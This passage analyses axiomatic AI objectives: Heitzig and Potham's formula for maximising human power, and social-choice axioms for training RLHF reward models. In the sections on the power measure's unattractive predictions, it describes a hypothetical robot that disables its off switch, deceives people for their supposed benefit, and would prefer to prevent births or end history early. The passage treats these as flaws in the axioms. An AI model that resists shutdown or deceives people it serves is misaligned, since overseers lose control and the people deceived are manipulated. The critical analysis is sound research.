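for some increasing functions f and F. The axioms don't determine these functions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone reaches a goal at the next step. Ignoring discounting, the capability is 0.5 if f(x) = x, but it could also be 0.71 (with f(x) = x²) or 0.25 (with f(x) = √x). Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms, but found them hard to defend or too complicated. They made what they call a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest form, in which C is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by a factor γₕ for each step of delay.

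### One person's power

Relabelling someone's goals or adding a goal they can't reach must not change their power. Together with an independence axiom, these requirements make power a function of a sum, Σ f(C), over the person's goals.

The next axiom is the principle of transfers in reverse. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, because a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. Delay invariance then requires that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor leave the ranking of situations unchanged, which makes f a power function. Finally, additivity requires that power in two unrelated parts of life add up, which gives a logarithm:

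I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ > 1

The sum is an effective number of goals, and I is its base-2 logarithm, in bits. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth 0 bits, because each outcome has a capability of ½ and the four squares add up to 1.

The additivity step is not exact. The proof assumes that the capability for two unrelated goals together is the product of the separate capabilities. But if γₕ = 0.99 and someone is certain to be able to reach both goals at the next step, the capability is 0.99 for each goal and also for the pair, while the product is 0.98. The error is small here but grows with heavier discounting.

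The list of goals matters more. Every goal counts equally, so replacing "visit Italy" with "visit Rome" and "visit Milan" raises a traveller's power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that a robot maximizing this kind of power can exploit the choice of list. They also give a reason to use a list. Empowerment, an older measure, counts how much a person's actions can influence the world, whatever the person wants. In one of their examples, it gives 9 bits to a board of seven switches that help with none of the person's four goals, and only 3.7 bits to an interface through which the person can reach all four.

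### Everyone's present power

Besides anonymity and the requirement that more power for anyone is better, four axioms lead to the formula for a group:

1. **Independence.** Someone with the same power in two situations must not affect how the robot ranks them. Total power therefore has the form P = F(Σ f(I)), with one term per person.
2. **Delay invariance.** Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor takes the same number of bits from everyone, and this must not change the ranking. Whether a small trade of power between two people is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the slopes of f at their two levels. Subtracting bits from both must leave this ratio unchanged, so the slope has to be constant or exponential. That leaves three forms for f(I): I, 2^(ξI) and −2^(−ξI), where ξ > 0.
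3. **The principle of transfers.** Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, which only −2^(−ξI) guarantees.
4. **Additivity.** If there is only one person, P must add up across unrelated parts of life. Adding bits multiplies the terms 2^(−ξI), so F has to turn products into sums.

The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ is inequality aversion. The table shows four cases.

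| Each person's power in bits | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 3 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0, 3, 3 | −0.32 | −0.04 |

Two people with 3 bits in total can score worse than two people with 2. At ξ = 1, no gain to the second person makes up for the first person losing their only bit. If two others gain, as in the last two rows, their gains can outweigh that loss at ξ = 1 but not at ξ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, who start with 1 bit each, cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For this to hold with eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. Someone with a tenth of a bit less power than another person would then count about ten times as much.

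The formula ranks any fixed group's situations in the same way as Atkinson's welfare function does when applied to effective numbers of goals instead of incomes, with ε = 1 + ξ. Delay invariance corresponds to scale invariance, since subtracting bits means dividing the number of goals. But ξ must be positive, so the axioms exclude ε = 1, the value the United Nations uses for human development.

The principle of transfers contributes less than it seems to. Another of the paper's axioms, disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power change nothing. The function f must therefore approach zero as power grows, which already excludes the other two forms. So the inequality aversion follows from disempowerment focus, which readers might accept without noticing that it concerns inequality.

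### A conflict between two requirements

Heitzig and Potham also require that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal on each person's list, so that nobody's power is negative. But under this requirement, the delay invariance axiom excludes nothing. The axiom concerns cases in which every capability shrinks by the same factor, and no such case can occur because the present state always satisfies some goal, whose capability is therefore 1.

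Under this requirement, a delay can also reverse the formula's ranking. Powers of (1, 1) and (0, 3) correspond to effective numbers of goals of (2, 2) and (1, 8). Suppose each person has already reached one of these goals and the rest lie ahead. With ζ = 2 and γₕ = 0.99, a delay of 50 steps reduces the contribution of the remaining goals to 37 percent of what it was, so the effective numbers become (1.37, 1.37) and (1, 3.56). At ξ = 1 the scores are −0.55 and −0.36, so the robot now prefers the unequal case.

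Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume the opposite, that nobody has reached any goal at the start. Delay invariance then applies, but a person who can't reach any goal on their list has a power of minus infinity. If the robot can't help that person, P is minus infinity whatever the robot does for everyone else. A designer has to give up one of the two requirements or restate delay invariance, and the paper's axioms don't determine which.

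### Time and uncertainty

Similar axioms apply to a sequence of moments. They give

T = −log₂ Σ γᵣ^t 2^(−ηP)

where the sum covers present and future moments, t counts steps from now, γᵣ discounts later ones, and η sets how much the robot dislikes uneven power over time. Heitzig and Potham say that the axioms also allow a plain discounted sum of P and a form with negative η, which favours unevenness. They choose a positive η to discourage the robot from trading power at one time against power at another. But they have also applied disempowerment focus to time, by requiring that an extra final moment of unlimited power change nothing. Both alternatives violate that axiom, so the sign of η isn't really open.

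The sign of the last parameter, ρ, is open. It governs uncertainty about which future will occur:

L = −log₂ (average of 2^(−ρT))

Suppose one action leads to T = 1 for certain and another leads to T = 0 or T = 2 with equal probability. At ρ = 1, the gamble scores 0.68 and the certain action scores 1. The axioms also allow the ordinary average, which makes the robot indifferent, or a negative ρ, which makes it prefer the gamble. Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

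### What the derivation leaves open

| Choice | What it affects | How Heitzig and Potham treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and model of human behaviour | What counts as power | Take them as given |
| f and F for a single goal | How much a chance of success counts | Choose the simplest form |
| γₕ and γᵣ | The weight of delayed goals and of future power | Allow any value between 0 and 1 |
| ζ | Preference for reliable success | Require more than 1 and suggest 2 |
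| ξ | Inequality aversion between people | Allow any positive value |
| η | Aversion to uneven power over time | Allow any positive value |
| ρ | Aversion to uncertainty | Choose a positive sign; a value of 1 simplifies calculation |
| Order of aggregation | Whose fortunes the robot compares | Combine people first, then time |
| βᵣ | How strictly the robot maximizes | Keep it limited in case the measure is wrong |

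The order of aggregation can matter as much as a parameter. Suppose two people take turns having 2 bits of power while the other has 0, or one of them always has 2 and the other always has 0. P is the same at every moment in both cases, so the robot is indifferent. If it combined each person's power over time first, it would prefer taking turns if ρ = 1, ξ were above 1 and there were little discounting. Heitzig and Potham describe this alternative and give mainly pragmatic reasons for not using it.

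An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), shows what the axioms added. It already required independence and the principle of transfers. Heitzig and Potham called constant absolute inequality aversion, which gives the term −2^(−ξI), "a natural choice", and set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. They described the logarithm in individual power as somewhat arbitrary. The robot's reward at each moment was −(Σ 2^(−ξI))^η, which equals −2^(−ηP) in the later version.

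So the derivation produced almost the same formula, except that ξ is no longer fixed and ρ is added. Its main contribution is to replace the claim that the function is "natural" with conditions that critics can test. With the 2025 version, critics could only ask whether another function would be equally natural. They can now check whether delay invariance, one of the conditions in the 2026 version, is acceptable, and find that it conflicts with another requirement.

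### When the predictions are attractive

We can also judge the axioms by how the robot would behave. Heitzig and Potham worked out small examples in which the robot asks people to confirm their commands. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done, makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and has a γₕ of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, it does the wrong task 10 percent of the time. Asking for confirmation once, and starting again whenever the answers conflict, reduces this to about 1 percent. At ζ = 2 the person's power rises from 0.67 to 0.89 bits, despite the delay. The delay from asking a second time would outweigh the gain in accuracy. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham predicted two requests for confirmation, because they left the time taken by the final, successful round out of the discounting.

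The robot also tends to split resources equally between two people, provided that power doesn't rise too steeply with resources. If a person's power in bits is the square of their share of one unit, the robot gives everything to one person at ξ = 1, because P is then −0.58, compared with −0.75 for an equal split. At ξ = 4 it splits the unit equally. Someone who objects to giving everything to one person can therefore ask for a higher ξ and keep the axioms.

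The number of options the robot offers also depends on the parameter ζ. Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot won't overwhelm people with options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In one of their models, a robot with ζ = 2 would offer about 19 options to a person with a rationality parameter of 3, who would pick the one they wanted only 53 percent of the time. With ζ = 5, the robot would offer five options and the person would succeed 83 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham support ζ = 2 mainly with the symmetry and simplicity of the resulting formulas, but this example is a reason to prefer a higher value.

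### When they are not

The robot will usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it. The more people depend on its help, the less pausing it allows. Suppose a person can effectively reach 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, ξ and η are both 1, and γᵣ is 0.99. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled if it expects to be paused for less than about 9 percent of steps. If the person could reach only 10 goals without help, the limit falls to about one step in 800.

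The limits for a destroy button are stricter because the loss of help is permanent. In the case with 90 goals, a robot that expects people to pause it 1 percent of the time enables the destroy button only if it estimates the chance of their using that button at below about one in 1,200 at each step. The axioms treat all goals alike, so the ability to destroy the robot counts as one more goal alongside the other hundred. If the chance of use were one in 100, that ability would have to count as much as about 14 ordinary goals for the robot to enable the button.

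The robot's behavior is defensible here, since by assumption it does help and destroying it would be a mistake. But people usually want an off switch because a robot may be wrong about whether it helps, and the example leaves that possibility out. The result therefore points first to a flaw in the robot's model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to that model a chance that the robot becomes corrupted. If the robot still disabled the button when its model included a realistic chance of error, the result would count against equal treatment of goals.

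Manipulation is harder to excuse. The 2025 version describes a game in which two people each choose a bold or a cautious action. If both are bold, each reaches their goal with probability 1/6, and if both are cautious, with probability 3/4. If only one is bold, that person is certain to succeed, and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. Each does best by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. With correct beliefs, one ends up bold and the other cautious. But if the robot makes each of them falsely believe that the other will be bold, both are cautious. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8.

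In this game the robot gains from the deception at every permitted value of ζ and ξ, so changing them doesn't help. This is because the first axiom about capability makes only the probabilities of events matter, so someone who succeeds because of a trick counts as having as much power as someone who succeeds by an informed choice. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate power. But this defence assumes that the measure is right, which is the point in dispute. They also suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. Someone would have to stipulate the size of that penalty, whereas an axiom that made capability depend on accurate beliefs would address the objection directly.

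Disempowerment focus has a worse consequence. If adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing, adding anyone with less must lower P. Two people with 1 bit each score 0 at ξ = 1, and four such people score −1. The version for time implies that each additional step with finite power lowers T. At η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.99, a history of a thousand steps, each with a P of 1, scores −5.6, while a history that ends after one step with a P of 0 scores 0. A robot that could prevent births or end history early would have a reason to do so.

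Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, and their framework uses a fixed set of people. Designers could also give all possible futures the same length. A better repair for P replaces disempowerment focus with the population principle, which means averaging the terms 2^(−ξI) instead of adding them. Rankings for a group of fixed size stay the same, but the principle of transfers is then needed to exclude the other two forms.

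A bad result therefore counts most strongly against an axiom when it holds for every permitted parameter value and in a more realistic model. The deception and the preference for fewer people meet the first condition. An intuition could still be mistaken, but "don't deceive people for their own good" and "don't end history early" are at least as secure as delay invariance.

### Experiments that could help

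Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment put a robot and one person in a small grid world. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way without knowing the person's goal. Because the experiment included only one person, it couldn't test the axioms about fairness.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) provide a better setting in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained simulated assistants to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals in the same grid. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96 percent of random layouts, depending on the trained assistant's abilities and objective. They then tried an assistant that maximized the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased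 the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

Researchers could rerun these layouts with P at several values of ξ, and with versions that each drop or replace one axiom. They should vary the number of bystanders and include layouts in which the assistant can deceive people or end the episode early. To avoid judging each objective by its own measure, they should count how often each person reaches the goal they are actually pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to monitor a deployed system using such counts, taken from interaction logs, together with the rate at which people would succeed by chance. They advise against training on the result, because using a measurement as a reward corrupts it.

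Surveys could test the axioms. Respondents could rank a pair of people who each have two job offers against a pair in which one person has one offer and the other has eight. They could then rank the pairs again, supposing that every offer that would mean a change of job started five years later. If many people changed their ranking and stood by the change after seeing that it conflicts with delay invariance, designers would have reason to give up that axiom, and with it the argument for the exponential form.

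## Can one reward model satisfy the axioms of fair aggregation?

The axioms for human power determine what an AI agent should pursue without using people's judgements about what they value. Most developers of language models instead let people's judgements define good behaviour, and some researchers use axioms only to decide how to combine those judgements.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

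### A training loss that acts as a voting rule

For each comparison, standard training adds this amount to the loss, where r is a response's score:

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The loss is small when the response the rater picked scores much higher than the other. This formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If raters share a standard and sometimes make mistakes in applying it, minimizing the loss is a sensible way to estimate that standard. But if they disagree about what a good response is, minimizing the loss also settles their disagreement, as an election would.

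*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what is known about reward model training as an election. With unlimited comparisons and no limits on the score each response can receive, training ranks responses by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is the Borda rule.

Suppose five raters compare three responses. Three rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other two rank Y first, Z second and X third. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each alternative. Y wins 40 percent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, an average of 70 percent. Minimizing the loss puts Y's score 0.31 above X's and Z's score 1.24 below X's. Y therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer X to Y.

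This result is defensible because two raters put X last and nobody put Y last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring widely acceptable responses over divisive ones. But processing the raters' answers before training can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments first replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer and treat the rest as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. X wins two and Y wins one, so X comes first.

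The ranking also depends on which responses are compared. If the language model also writes three close paraphrases of Y, and raters choose between the versions of Y at random, each version wins 58 percent of its comparisons on average. X still wins 60 percent and moves into first place, although no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but developers then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

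### Two axioms and a warning

Two axioms are central to this research:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the majority's preferences on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

In the example, standard training satisfies Pareto optimality, since Y scores higher than Z. It violates pairwise majority consistency, because its ranking differs from the majority's, which is X, Y, Z.

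The majority's preferences don't always form a ranking, because one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to this setting. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, any rule that always produces a complete and consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only the raters' views on that pair must always follow a single rater. Le Breton and Trannoy adapted the same conditions for merging experts' inequality rankings. The Borda rule doesn't follow a single rater, but it violates the condition about pairs. In the example, Y beats X only because Z is also available.

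### Why training can reverse a unanimous preference

Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has rated, so they compute scores from features of the text instead of assigning each response a score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) began the study of whether reward models can satisfy the axioms under this constraint. The paper assumes that each response has a list of numerical features and that its score is a weighted sum of them. This resembles a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights, which the developers don't know.

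This rules out many rankings. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the other four orders are impossible.

Ge and colleagues prove that training can then violate both axioms for a wide class of loss functions, including the standard one. Their proof uses six responses and two groups of raters who disagree about almost every pair. The disputed pairs almost completely determine the weights, which reverse the order of two similar responses that all the raters rank the same way. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof, but show in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

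Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a single rater and three responses. With particular numbers filled in, the case looks like this:

| Response | Features | Rater's own score, weights (0.5, 1) | Trained score, weights (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

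The rater ranks a first, c second and b third. Suppose the weight vector can point in any direction but must have length 1. Weights in the rater's direction would rank all three pairs correctly, with a total loss of 1.68. The trained weights rank b above c but have a total loss of only 1.34. Ranking b and c correctly can't reduce the loss by much because their features are similar, while increasing a's lead over both reduces the loss on the other two pairs.

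Standard training has no such length limit, but disagreement among raters has a similar effect. If some raters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, training penalizes a large score difference in either direction, which keeps the weights small. The most frequent comparisons, and those between very different responses, then have the most influence on the weights.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

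Ge and colleagues show that training only on the majority's preferences secures pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and that no rule based on majorities alone can guarantee Pareto optimality in their setting. If no weights produce the majority's ranking, such a rule has to reverse the majority on at least one pair. It treats a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous one, so it may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

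Their own rule uses both kinds of information:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, and list the pairs on which all raters agree.
2. Go through the responses in order of wins. Give first place to the first one that some set of weights can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference.
3. Keep that response in place and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

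Each check is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly. The rule satisfies both axioms and two more, which require that a response ranked first by a majority comes first and that a winning response still wins if a rater moves it up. The proof assumes that some set of weights is consistent with all the unanimous preferences, which is true if every rater ranks responses by a weighted sum.

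The rule gives up another attractive condition, separability, which requires that if two groups of raters each produce the same combined ranking, merging the groups also produces that ranking. The Kemeny rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements with raters, satisfies separability in this setting but can violate Pareto optimality. If researchers force it to respect unanimous preferences, it loses separability. Researchers choosing between these rules therefore also have to judge which condition matters more, much as they do when choosing between families of inequality indices.

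### Larger models, better data and richer features

A larger reward model can produce more rankings, but standard training can still violate Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their proofs construct a difficult dataset for each size of model, so they don't show how often violations happen in ordinary data.

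They also treat written principles, rather than people, as voters. When developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, responses can be ranked on each principle. Pareto optimality is more relevant here, because three rankings will agree on a pair of responses much more often than the rankings of thousands of people will. A reward model that violates it gives some response a higher score than one that is better on every principle.

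They propose changing the data. If the differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space, training with a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality, as long as at least two voters differ. In practice, developers could approximate this by rescaling the differences and giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison. Training can still fail when the directions are even but the sizes vary.

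Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable there. If 51 percent of the votes follow one principle and 49 percent follow another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first principle alone. If two in every hundred votes then change sides, the reward must switch completely to the second. A compromise seems more reasonable in many applications.

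Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features can cause problems. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into a part that arises because the features fail to distinguish responses that raters treat differently, and a part that arises because the raters' combined preferences don't fit any set of scores. Their example is a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. If the features can't tell two of the responses apart, they hide the cycle, and all the avoidable loss comes from that failure to distinguish. Once the features distinguish all three, all of it comes from the cycle, which no set of scores can fit.

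In experiments with synthetic data and with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first part fell and the second rose as the features became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If the more detailed features contain everything the coarser ones did, the best possible fit is at least as good, because the model can leave the extra detail unused. In the example of the cycle, the lowest possible total is the same with either set of features. In the synthetic data, at least, each level of detail includes the one before, so a higher total with more detailed features must come from imperfect fitting.

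### What it costs to enforce the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that some weighted sum fits the raters' preferences. They add an adjustment, called slack, to each response's weighted sum and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, they first remove enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous preference.

Someone has to choose the margin by which a preferred response must win. Slack alone can rank four responses, without using their features, by spacing them one margin apart, which takes a total of four margins of slack. In general, ranking m responses never takes more than about m²/4 margins of slack, and some cases need at least half of that. Choosing a smaller margin can make the total as small as one likes, so the total is weak evidence of how much raters lose.

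A more practical difficulty is that a new response has no slack, so only the weighted sum is useful after training, and minimizing slack can produce a poor weighted sum. Suppose four responses have one feature each, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only rater ranks −1 first, then −2, then 60, then −3. A negative weight gives the smallest slack but gets four of the six pairs wrong, whereas a positive weight gets only two wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for pairs that the weighted sum alone misorders.

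They tested these methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 500 cases, five people ranked four statements. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method's weighted sum reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Smallest slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
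| Slack plus penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The paper's introduction calls the improvement "a 16.12% reduction", but this is the difference in percentage points, and the number of reversals fell by 92 percent. However, the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they used to fit the weights, and the new methods are designed specifically to avoid them. The result shows that some weights nearly satisfy the axioms on these data. A test on new statements would show whether the advantage carries over to responses that nobody has rated.

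### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but anyone averse to inequality prefers the first. If each rater makes a single comparison, they split evenly, just as they would if none of them cared which response they got. Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the distribution of preferences. Developers could then apply a welfare function such as Atkinson's to the raters themselves, though they would have to choose its parameter.

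Another approach replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, which chooses responses at random with probabilities set so that, on average, raters prefer its response to that of any other method at least half the time. In a cycle with equal majorities, it picks each of the three responses a third of the time. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. According to Halpern and colleagues, this method has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss of average welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind. But in the example with five raters, it always picks X, which two of them rank last.

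### Letting people choose the axioms

Researchers chose the axioms discussed so far. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) proposes treating each person's own view of what makes a decision acceptable as an axiom. It describes a decision by the information that went into it, the rule used and the outcome. Some people care only about the outcome, others only about the rule, and others about a combination.

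These views can be hard to combine. Suppose Ann wants a chatbot to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones, and doesn't care which rule it follows. Bob insists on the rule "always answer", and Carla on "always refuse". Developers could apply Bob's rule to harmless requests and Carla's to dangerous ones to try to satisfy two people each time, but this amounts to a third rule, which only Ann accepts. If the developers told Bob that the chatbot had followed his rule when it answered a harmless request, they would deceive him, because under his rule it would have answered a dangerous one too.

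Abramowitz and Mattei describe a related problem, the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which a set of requirements determines an outcome in every case, but the rule that produces those outcomes violates the requirements. The paradox can't arise if everyone's requirements concern only the information and the outcome. Their framework therefore helps show when a compromise satisfies the people it is meant for, but it doesn't provide a way to choose whose requirements should prevail when they conflict.

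### Does a fair procedure make the result right?

Unlike axioms for inequality, which constrain the content of a value, axioms for reward models constrain how opinions about it are combined. Under the principle of transfers, (3, 7) is less unequal than (2, 8) whatever anyone thinks. But if every rater judged (2, 8) to be less unequal, Pareto optimality would require a reward model for equality to agree with them. The surveys of inequality axioms suggest that majorities could also disagree with the principle, since in one comparison from 1992 more students rejected its ranking than accepted it.

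Whether a fair procedure is enough depends on the question. If raters differ only over whether they prefer a formal or friendly tone, there may be nothing to get right beyond their preferences. But if they all prefer a fluent medical answer with the wrong dose to a correct one, Pareto optimality requires the wrong answer to score higher. On a contested moral question, a fair procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept the outcome without showing that the majority is right, though that reason is weak for people the developers never asked.

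Fair scores don't guarantee fair behaviour either, because the axioms constrain only the order of the scores, while later training also depends on the gaps between them. In an idealized version of that training, the language model's probability of giving a response becomes proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly the developers optimize. If the model originally gives X, Y and Z equally often, then with the scores from the example it gives Y 51 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent of the time at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse" and note that it can amplify majority views.

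Developers could test how much this matters in deployed systems. They could keep each rater's answers instead of only the majority's, set aside some pairs on which all raters agree, and count how often the reward model reverses the raters' ranking. They could also train several versions of a language model on the same answers, using the Borda rule, majority labels and the rule proposed by Ge and colleagues. If users got nearly the same responses from each version, the choice of voting rule would matter little in practice.

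Neither test would show that the responses are right. For factual questions, developers can compare the versions with expert-checked answers. For moral questions, they could ask people which rule they would accept before telling them which side each rule favours, and include people who are affected by the system but were never raters. If people who accepted a rule in advance still rejected its results after hearing the reasons for them, developers would have grounds to doubt that the procedure was enough.
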